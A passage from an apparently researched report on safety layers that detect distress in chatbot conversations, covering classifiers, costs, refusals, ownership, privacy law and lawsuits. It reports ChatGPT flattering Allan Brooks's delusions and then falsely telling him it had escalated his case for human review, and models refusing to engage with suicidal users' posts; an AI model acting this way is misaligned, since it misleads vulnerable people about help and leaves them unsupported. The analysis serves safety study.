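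*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) goes down to single tokens. At each step the large model proposes several candidates, and a small corrector reweights them:

P(token) ∝ M(token) × Q(token)

M is the large model's probability and Q is the corrector's. Suppose the large model, answering the job-loss message, gives 0.8 to "Here" (as in "Here are ten tips") and 0.2 to "I'm" (as in "I'm sorry"). If the corrector gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so "I'm" has a 69% chance. The user sees the first word almost at once. But both models must divide text into the same tokens, so the researchers paired Llama with Llama and Qwen with Qwen. A clinic that switched from one family to the other would need a new corrector.

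*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) avoids running a second model during use. It trains a "soft prompt", a string of numbers placed ahead of the user's message, to reproduce the effect of a safety checker, which suits a phone that can't run two models. The safety score of a small Llama model rose from 92.25% to 98.25%, even when scored by a different checker from the one the prompt was trained to reproduce. But little of the separate layer remains, because nobody can read a soft prompt to see what rule it applies, and a developer has to train a new one for each model.

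### What the layer can see

A layer sees only what the application passes to it, and it is tempting to pass very little. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a checker for commercial use that is fast partly because it reads at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. In a long conversation, a remark about suicide could drop out of that window before the user asks about the bridges.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CompanionSafe* why the earlier text of a conversation matters. They simulated conversations in which users pushed AI companions towards harmful behavior such as manipulation or control. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, only 16% went wrong at the companion's first reply. Another 16% went wrong only in the last two turns. A test that stopped after one exchange would have missed most of these failures.

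Even if an existing checker can plug into any application, it may not detect the harms that matter there. Liao and colleagues gave their own policy to gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a general safety model, and compared it with a checker they had trained on failures from their simulations. On a measure that combines sensitivity and precision across categories, their checker scored 68 out of 100 and the general model scored 37. Some of that lead may come from their checker's training on simulated chats, but the gap is large.

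A layer can also read the model's internal activity along with its text, as *PGuard* (2026) does from inside the software that runs the model. *PGuard* gives each token a risk score and leaves the company to decide how to use it. Reading internal activity might reveal despair that the text doesn't express, as Anthropic's emotion readings did in a few examples, but only whoever runs the model can install such a layer.

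### A second opinion from the same model

Using one model for every role, as EthicMind does, means one supplier and one bill, but it also means the same mistakes are repeated across roles. If the model misreads 10% of messages about distress, a second model with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would catch nine tenths of those, leaving 1% of the messages misread. A second copy of the first model would make the same mistakes and still leave 10%. A real pair of models would probably leave between 1% and 10%.

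In the *Aligner* tests, having GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answers improved helpfulness more than a separate corrector did (26.6% against 17.5%), but improved harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%). For Beaver-7B, a much weaker model, self-criticism reduced harmlessness by 11.6%, while the corrector raised it by 9%.

Two methods that use the same model can also disagree. Lyu and colleagues also gave the same Llama model the four rules and asked it for a verdict directly, without the sixteen questions. The two methods reached the same outcome in 104 of 294 conversations, or 35%. They agreed 95% of the time on giving out medication doses, but only 49% of the time on whether a reply needed a crisis line. Neither method is a reliable standard for judging the other. A company that runs two checkers therefore needs a rule for disagreements. If either checker can block a reply, the pair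 will block more harmless replies than one would alone. If both must agree to block it, more harmful replies will get through.

### Before, during or after the reply

Users expect to see a model's words as it writes them, but the layer's checks delay them. For example, if a model writes a 300-token reply at 50 tokens a second and the layer has to read the finished reply, the user waits six seconds plus the time for the check. If the layer instead checks each sentence of about 20 tokens, the first words appear after 0.4 seconds plus a shorter check.

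The checks themselves can be very quick. *Persona Guardrail* reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, with 90% of checks finishing within about 60, not counting the time the message spends on the network. It manages this by giving its verdict as a single token. A checker that reasons in words first is slower. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, put language models used as checkers at typically five to ten times slower than small classifiers. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.)

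*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that waiting for a guardrail to reason usually isn't worthwhile, because the evidence that a reply is harmful tends to be in the reply itself. That seems right for bomb-making instructions. But the cheerful list of CV tips is wrong only because of the message it answers, so an emotional-ethical layer needs slow, reasoning-based checks more than an ordinary safety filter does, at least for doubtful cases.

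The fast checker in the same paper runs again at the end of each sentence and stops the reply as soon as the risk passes a threshold, so the user may see a reply break off halfway. If a check can't keep up with the model, the application can hold text back until the check finishes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that words then appear at roughly the checker's speed.

A check that runs after the reply is sent can be slow without delaying the reply, but it can't stop a bad reply from reaching the user. In a chat, the layer can still add a note before the next turn so that the model returns to what it missed, but this helps only if the user writes again.

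### What it costs to check every message

EthicMind's 1,571.2 tokens per turn with GPT-4o are 7.7 times the 204.9 of a plain reply. If a company saved the full layer for the riskiest 5% of messages, the average would be

0.95 × 204.9 + 0.05 × 1,571.2 = 273.2 tokens

or a third more than with no layer. For a million messages, that means 273 million tokens instead of 1.57 billion.

This leaves out the screening step that picks the 5%, which has to read every message. If GPT-4o did the screening and read about as much text as it does for a plain reply, it would add roughly 150 tokens per message, making the average double what it would be with no layer. A small classifier costs far less per token, so the saving depends on whether one is good enough at screening.

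Any risky message that the screen misses goes to the plain model. If the screen catches 90% of risky messages, one in ten gets no benefit from the layer, however good the layer is. But a false alarm adds only about 1,370 tokens and slows the reply, so the company can set a low threshold. OpenAI estimates that 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts. A screen that sends 5% of messages to the layer selects 50,000 in a million, a hundred times as many, which leaves a lot of room to include uncertain cases.

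The multiple of 7.7 also depends on the length of the conversation. The plain model received about 152 tokens of conversation and instructions, while each of EthicMind's three calls received 481. Most of the difference must therefore be the layer's own prompts and notes, although Deng and colleagues attribute the extra tokens mainly to resending the conversation with each call. Those prompts and notes stay about the same size as a conversation grows. With another 4,000 tokens of history in every call, the multiple would fall to about 3.2, though each reply would use many more tokens in total.

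### When the layer fails

A layer that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, the service can either keep answering without protection (failing open) or stop answering (failing closed). Slow checks force the same choice far more often than outages do. If a check hasn't finished after two seconds, the application has to send the reply unchecked or keep the user waiting.

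Lyu and colleagues measured a milder version of failing closed. When the model couldn't determine an answer, their layer defaulted to the worst case, for instance by treating a possible sign of crisis as real. On the 500 borderline health questions, it replaced 80 replies, added a referral to 364, and left only 56 unchanged. If it had treated undetermined answers as harmless, it would have replaced 24. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500 conversations.

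After seeing these figures, the clinicians chose to keep the cautious setting. There is no evidence yet that it catches crises the other settings would miss, and Lyu and colleagues say the layer isn't ready for users.

Failing open seems better for a general chatbot, because most messages are harmless and the model's own training still offers some protection. Failing closed makes more sense for an agent about to send an email or spend money, because a delay there rarely hurts anyone. The hardest case is a counseling application that relies on the layer to detect crises. It could turn away new conversations during a failure, but ending a conversation with someone already in distress could do more harm than an unchecked reply. The application can at least keep showing a fixed message with a crisis line, since that doesn't need a working classifier.

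### When the layer and the model disagree

A layer may call for a comforting reply when the model refuses to engage. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts from people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Most of the other models rarely did so, but many of their replies had other faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed.

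The researchers then tried two kinds of note that a layer might add. The first gave the model labels describing the post, with themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. On 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the labels cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Four of the eight models gave significantly more faulty replies with the labels, and none gave significantly fewer. On another collection, labels made Gemma 3 27B more attentive, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. Some of these replies recommended irrelevant sources of support or needless escalation.

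The second kind of note contained clinicians' instructions for the reply, such as acknowledging what the person had said, asking about immediate safety and helping them reach someone. Faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection. With both notes, no more than 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. A layer that only reports "this user may be suicidal" could therefore do harm, but adding instructions on how to answer helps a great deal. However, a language model scored the replies, and each post stood alone, so the study doesn't show how a distressed person would react.

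Even good instructions cut refusals only from 37% to 18.5% on a selection of posts that Phi-4-mini was especially likely to refuse. Goel and colleagues found that an internal pattern linked to refusing harmful requests also contributed to refusing these posts. Training a model to refuse requests for dangerous help may therefore make it turn away people who merely mention suicide. Suppressing the pattern almost ended refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but faulty replies rose from 48% to 72% of the total.

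*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the way a sudden refusal can worsen a user's existing distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, raises a similar concern and adds that a refusal can make it harder to find care. If the model refuses despite the layer's note, the layer can replace the refusal with a prepared reply or try another model.

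Sometimes a refusal is right, as when someone asks what dose of a drug is lethal. The reply can withhold the number and still respond to the person. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that refusals written on psychological principles scored higher on several aspects of quality. It also warns that a warm refusal can make a chatbot seem like a therapist.

The layer and the model can also conflict in the opposite way, by both adding the same warning. When Lyu and colleagues had the Llama model apply the rules directly, it flagged 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis line, though all 65 already contained 988 or 911. When asked only whether the reply contained a recognized crisis resource, the same model detected one in 54 of those 55. If a layer had acted on the flags, those users would have received the warning twice. A text search prevents this, but the one in this layer recognizes only American numbers,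 so it would miss a British helpline.

These problems grow as a company adds safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) put seven defenses against misuse around one model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. Without any defenses, the model refused eight. When each defense was tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the prompts. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused separately. Two of the defenses change the text that the model receives, which changes both the model's reply and the internal signals that other defenses read.

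These were defenses against attacks, not emotional layers, and the model was unusually permissive. But a layer that adds notes to messages also changes the model's input, so testing it separately from a company's other filters could badly underestimate needless refusals.

### Comparing the four ways to step in

The trade-offs also depend on what the layer does after reading a message. The table assumes the layer has already classified the message.

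| What the layer does | Delay | Cost | What the user notices | Harm when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the model with a note | Short for a fixed note, longer if other calls must write it | Low for a short note, 7.7 times the tokens for EthicMind | Usually only a change of tone | An awkward or mistaken reply, and the model may ignore the note |
| Rewrites the reply | The whole reply, or one sentence at a time | A second model's work on each reply it corrects | A slower start, but not the edit itself | A missing warning or a changed meaning that the user can't detect |
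| Routes to another model | Depends on the other model, up to minutes for slow reasoning | The difference in price between the models | A change of tone or speed, and perhaps a label | A colder or slower reply just after the user has confided something |
| Interrupts with a crisis line or a person | Almost none for a crisis line, longer for a person | Almost nothing for a crisis line, high for trained staff | Everything | Annoyance and lost trust, or an unwanted call to someone else |

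A note is the best default for the job-loss message because it takes little effort to add and does little harm if the user was only tired of writing applications.

Rewriting deserves extra caution because its mistakes are harder to notice than those of other interventions. A user who is shown an unnecessary crisis line can complain, and ChatGPT's users noticed the router within weeks. But if a rewrite removes a useful warning, nobody outside the company can tell, because users never see the original draft. The company can find such mistakes only if it keeps both versions and has someone compare them.

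## Who controls the layer, and who answers for its mistakes?

Whoever owns a layer decides what it protects and which of its actions count as mistakes. The owner could be the company that makes the model, a company that builds an application on it, or the user, and each would want much the same software to do different things.

### Three possible owners

OpenAI owns both ChatGPT's models and the safeguards around them. A model maker that owns both can fix a problem in whichever is easier to change, and it sees enough conversations to notice rare failures. But it applies one company's values to everyone, and it mostly evaluates its own work. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warned that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Commercial interests also matter, and may have influenced OpenAI's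 decision to remove the router.

A company that builds an application knows more about its users than the model's developer does, and can choose values that suit them. A clinic wants its patients to recover, while a companion app that charges by the month earns more when users stay. If each application's layer detects that a user is lonely, the clinic's might suggest calling a friend, while the companion app's might have the character say how much it has missed the user. Both layers could use the same classifier, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference in how they respond.

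Watson and colleagues' superego comes closest to a layer that the user owns. The user gets rules that no company has shaped to increase its own revenue. But the layer follows the user's judgment even when it is impaired. The fictional diary writer in Kim's test, who stopped taking medication and made grandiose plans, would probably have switched off any warning about such plans.

One remedy is to let people set rules while they are well and make those rules slow to cancel. A user might write, "If I sleep under four hours three nights running, ask me to ring my sister." Psychiatric patients sometimes write similar instructions for their doctors, but nobody seems to have tested such rules in a layer. Watson and colleagues rely instead on their universal ethical floor, which somebody other than the user has to write.

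### Other uses for a record of someone's moods

A layer that follows someone over time builds up a record of their moods, which insurers, employers and advertisers might want to see. The company that holds the record could also misuse it without sharing it, for example by offering a discounted subscription on the evenings when a user's mood is lowest.

John Jacquez, a Californian with schizoaffective disorder, makes a similar accusation against OpenAI. In Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years Says ChatGPT Sent*, he says the company took his data and "used it against me to capture me further". This is one side's account in a lawsuit. A flattering chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could produce the same experience without anyone building an emotional profile, and users can't easily tell the difference.

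China has the most specific rules on this. Its Interim Measures for human-like AI services forbid companies to make psychological control or addiction a goal of the service (full text in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Users can copy and delete their chat history. A company needs explicit consent, or another basis in law, to give that history to a third party, and separate consent to train a model on the sensitive parts.

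The restriction on third parties could affect protective layers too. A companion app that uses an outside supplier's crisis classifier on every message is sending intimate conversations to another company. The app may need the user's consent for this, depending on whether Chinese law treats the supplier as a third party or as working on the app's behalf. A classifier small enough to run on the user's phone avoids this question because the supplier doesn't receive the messages.

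The Measures also require companies to collect some personal information, including an emergency contact, because they may have to call that person. A layer can't protect users this way without more information about them. Companies can still keep these records from their advertising and user retention teams, and delete them after a fixed time, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries.

### Who may say what a person feels?

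*Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* starts with a program that scored a job candidate's video interview as low in enthusiasm. The candidate had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score. The paper proposes "affective sovereignty", the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. The author argues that privacy rules don't cover this right because they protect data, and that transparency doesn't secure it because knowing that a program has labelled you "anxious" doesn't let you correct the label.

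The proposal turns the right into a cost that the software tries to keep low. In simplified notation:

R = L + λO + μM

L is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction, O penalizes contradicting what the user says about their own feelings, and M penalizes manipulating those feelings. The weights λ and μ set how much O and M count.

Suppose the person who lost their job says they are tired, not sad, but the classifier assigns an 80% probability to "sad". If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and we ignore manipulation, recording "sad" has an expected loss of 0.2 + λ, and recording "tired" has an expected loss of 0.8. The program therefore records "tired" only if λ is above 0.6. If the probability of "sad" were 99%, λ would have to be above 0.98. A modest λ lets the user overrule the classifier only when the classifier's confidence is low. To make the user the final interpreter in every case, the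 designer needs a λ of at least 1 in this example, or a fixed rule.

The proposal does add such rules, through a procedure called DRIFT (Dynamic Risk and Interpretability Feedback Throttling). Before the program acts on a reading, DRIFT checks how uncertain the reading is, whether acting on it would break the user's stated preferences, and whether the action looks coercive. If a check fails, the program asks the user, who can confirm the reading, correct it or decline to answer. A machine-readable "contract" stores the user's preferences, and can list the emotions the program may ask about and cap how often it interrupts. A cap would have helped Kim's hypothetical user who got 25 check-ins in a month, though it should exempt emergencies.

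In simulations with ten random starting points, DRIFT reduced how often the program contradicted the user's self-report from 32.4% to 14.1%. The rate at which it repeated a mistake after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. It also handed about 70% of decisions back to the user, which the author regards as respect rather than inefficiency.

The 14.1% is hard to interpret because a program that makes fewer judgments has fewer chances to contradict the user, and the article doesn't specify what the figure is a share of. If it is a share of the judgments the program still made, DRIFT more than halved the rate. If it is a share of all decisions, the program contradicted the user in 14.1 of every 30 judgments it still made, or 47%, which is worse than before. The article presents the results as a test of the mechanism, and a planned study with 48 people had not yet taken place. In a live chat,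 users would also soon tire of being asked to check most of the program's readings.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, bases affective sovereignty on the limits of measuring emotion. That argument fits the way most emotion classifiers are trained. If the training labels are onlookers' guesses, there is little reason to let the classifier overrule the person who had the feeling.

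But people in danger often say they are fine, and someone in a manic episode may sincerely report feeling wonderful. A layer can handle this by assessing risk separately from how the user labels their feelings. If it noted that a user was sad and they say they are tired, it can correct the note and still ask about their remark that they don't see the point any more. The user decides what to call the feeling, but sleeping two hours a night is a reason to check on them either way.

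### Warning signs that nobody acted on

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks, in a 300-hour conversation of more than a million words. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

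With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT on how people use ChatGPT emotionally. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes these classifiers, which OpenAI had already made public. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

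Adler ran the classifiers months later, so his figures don't show that OpenAI was being alerted in May. Landymore found no sign that the company was using these tools on live conversations. The percentages are also hard to interpret without figures for ordinary chats. A score of 85% would be a strong signal if the same classifier marked 10% of messages in a normal conversation as unwavering agreement, but a weak one if it marked 70%. Still, OpenAI owned the tools, and Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

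When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked as a high-severity incident. None of this was true. ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he wrote to the company to check.

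This is a hazard of keeping the layer separate from the model. A model with no information about the layer may still answer questions about it, and someone who believes help is on the way may stop looking for it. The simplest fix is to have the layer send the model a record of what has and hasn't been done. Adler similarly recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly.

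Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and got no better response.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to distress, including by directing people to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. Its reply addresses the model's behavior, but doesn't explain why nobody used the classifiers or why support failed to recognize the report.

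The illustrative classifier raises roughly 10,470 alarms per million messages. At three minutes each, one person would need about 520 hours to read them. Automatic responses can deal with most of these alarms, but some need a person with enough time and authority to act.

A human reviewer can also make the wrong decision. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a complaint by a woman whose former partner used GPT-4o to produce false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged the man as a threat, but a member of the company's security team reviewed his account and restored it the next day, even though one chat was titled "Violence list expansion". Police later arrested him on charges that included four counts of making bomb threats.

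### What the law now requires

New York, California and China all require some AI services to detect distress and respond to it.

| Law | In force since | What the service must look for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, in suits by people who were harmed |
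| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | Extreme emotion, signs of dependence, serious financial loss, danger to life | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |

The start dates come from Mondaq for the two states and from Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) for China.

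The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details. A layer that reads users' messages, checks the replies and shows a crisis line would meet most of these requirements. In principle, a well-trained model could do the same without a layer.

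From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. A layer can count the referrals it issues, but if the model mentions crisis lines in its replies, the operator would need separate software to find and count the mentions. The reporting duty is therefore a practical reason to have a layer even if the model already responds well.

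**New York.** The duty in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) is similar: an AI companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to help. A layer could satisfy this, but it could also be what brings an application under the law. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a copy of the law's text, an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

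- remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The law lists "emotional recognition algorithms" among the technologies such a system may use, and its definition includes software that interprets emotion in text. Suppose a company adds a layer to a plain journaling app, and the layer remembers the user's moods and asks whether they are sleeping well. The layer supplies the first two items on the list and possibly the third. The company could still argue that the app was not designed to simulate a relationship, and the law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Even so, a careful lawyer would want to review the layer before launch.

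California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do. It covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A layer that adds warmth and memory makes that capability easier to prove.

Neither state law would have required ChatGPT to do anything about Brooks's delusions of grandeur, because both concern suicide and self-harm. The phrase "don't see the point any more" in the job-loss message may or may not count as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and a company that searched only for explicit phrases might argue that it had complied.

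China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and sustain emotional interaction with the public. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger or they face a serious financial loss, the company must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also watch for dependence, show pop-up reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and give a time notice after every two hours of continuous use.

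The Measures come close to requiring an emotional-ethical layer. They require companies to switch on each safeguard at the same time as the feature it protects. But a layer alone would not satisfy them, because they also regulate training data and ban pandering to users in ways that encourage emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Much of that pandering comes from how the company trained the model.

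Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper might lose the exemption if its layer sends a pupil questions about their worries week after week. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules are unlikely to apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad. The maximum fine is no more than New York can seek for two days of violations, so the power to stop a service matters more than the fine. App stores must also check a service's safety assessment before listing the service.

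Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a school's layer that reads only the words pupils type generally falls outside the ban. If the school adds a voice mode and the layer analyzes the tone of a pupil's voice, the ban could apply, and the school would have to show a medical or safety purpose.

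*Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* criticizes the Act for having no mechanism to enforce the ban at the moment a program makes an inference. The proposed contract would add one by disabling emotion readings in banned settings. This could work for companies that want to comply, but it wouldn't stop a company that leaves the contract out.

### When the model and the layer come from different companies

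Suppose a clinic's application uses a model from one company and a layer from another, and the person who lost their job gets ten CV tips and later harms themselves. The layer may have classified the message as harmless, added a good note that did not change the model's reply, or raised an alarm that the clinic had assigned nobody to receive. Each supplier could blame the other or the clinic.

The California and New York laws mostly avoid this problem by putting the duty on the operator, the business that offers the chatbot to users. This is simple for users, who know whose application they were using. The clinic has to recover its losses from its suppliers through its contracts. Its position is weak because it can't inspect the model and may have only the supplier's test scores for the layer. Such scores can fall sharply on different messages, as the specificity of Verily's filter did.

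China's Measures put the duty on the "provider". In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the Measures for leaving unclear who is being regulated, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. Under such a division, the clinic might have to respond to alarms, the layer's supplier to disclose how many crises its classifier misses, and the model's maker to warn customers before an update. 董 and 汪 also want the rules to consider users' mental condition when defining who is vulnerable, instead of relying on age. That would protect more of the people at risk, but companies would have to identify them.

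Dividing the blame requires records. To work out what went wrong with the job-loss message, an investigator would need the message, the layer's interpretation of it, any note the layer added, the model's draft and the final reply. Privacy rules give companies reason to delete these same records. A reasonable compromise might be to keep them all for conversations that triggered an alarm and for a small random sample of the rest, because missed crises don't trigger alarms.

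### Lawsuits and the duty of care

The current suits against OpenAI won't settle how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI made both the model and its safeguards, but they may settle how much a company owes its users. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* reports on one such suit, Michael Lines's complaint of July 1, 2026. Lines alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, even though he repeatedly told it he was taking medication for bipolar disorder, and that OpenAI never flagged the chats for human review. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the complaint and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people to real-world support.

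On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which accuse OpenAI of negligence. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Jacquez alleges that GPT-4o is a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its risks. The stalking victim makes similar claims and also alleges negligence.

A negligence claim depends on a duty of care, which is a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Unlike the state companion laws, this duty doesn't require anyone to list the harms beforehand, so it could cover dependence and delusions like those of Brooks and Lines. But it is vague. Clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply to someone in distress, so a jury would often hear qualified experts on both sides.

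The remedies could also be worse than the safeguards they replace. Lines wants a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about self-harm. That would protect people from a chatbot that encourages them to hurt themselves, but it would cut others off just after they had confided in it.

Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Much of the stalking case rests on the claim that OpenAI's own system flagged the man, and a company that had never checked would have left no such evidence. Laws that require detection reduce this incentive by making it a violation not to check, but only for the harms they name. A company might still prefer not to measure how often its chatbot flatters people.

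California legislators have considered going further with another bill, SB 1119. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, calling its obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, an industry group, objected that it overlapped with SB 243. An article in Just Security, by contrast, calls for the federal government to regulate the risks more proactively and comprehensively, which might also spare companies from following different rules in each state.

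Another group, the American Innovators Network, argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. This seems the most serious objection, because setting up a protocol, a tested classifier and trained reviewers costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Small companies could share the cost by renting a layer from a specialist supplier, but then they would be legally responsible for software they can't inspect.
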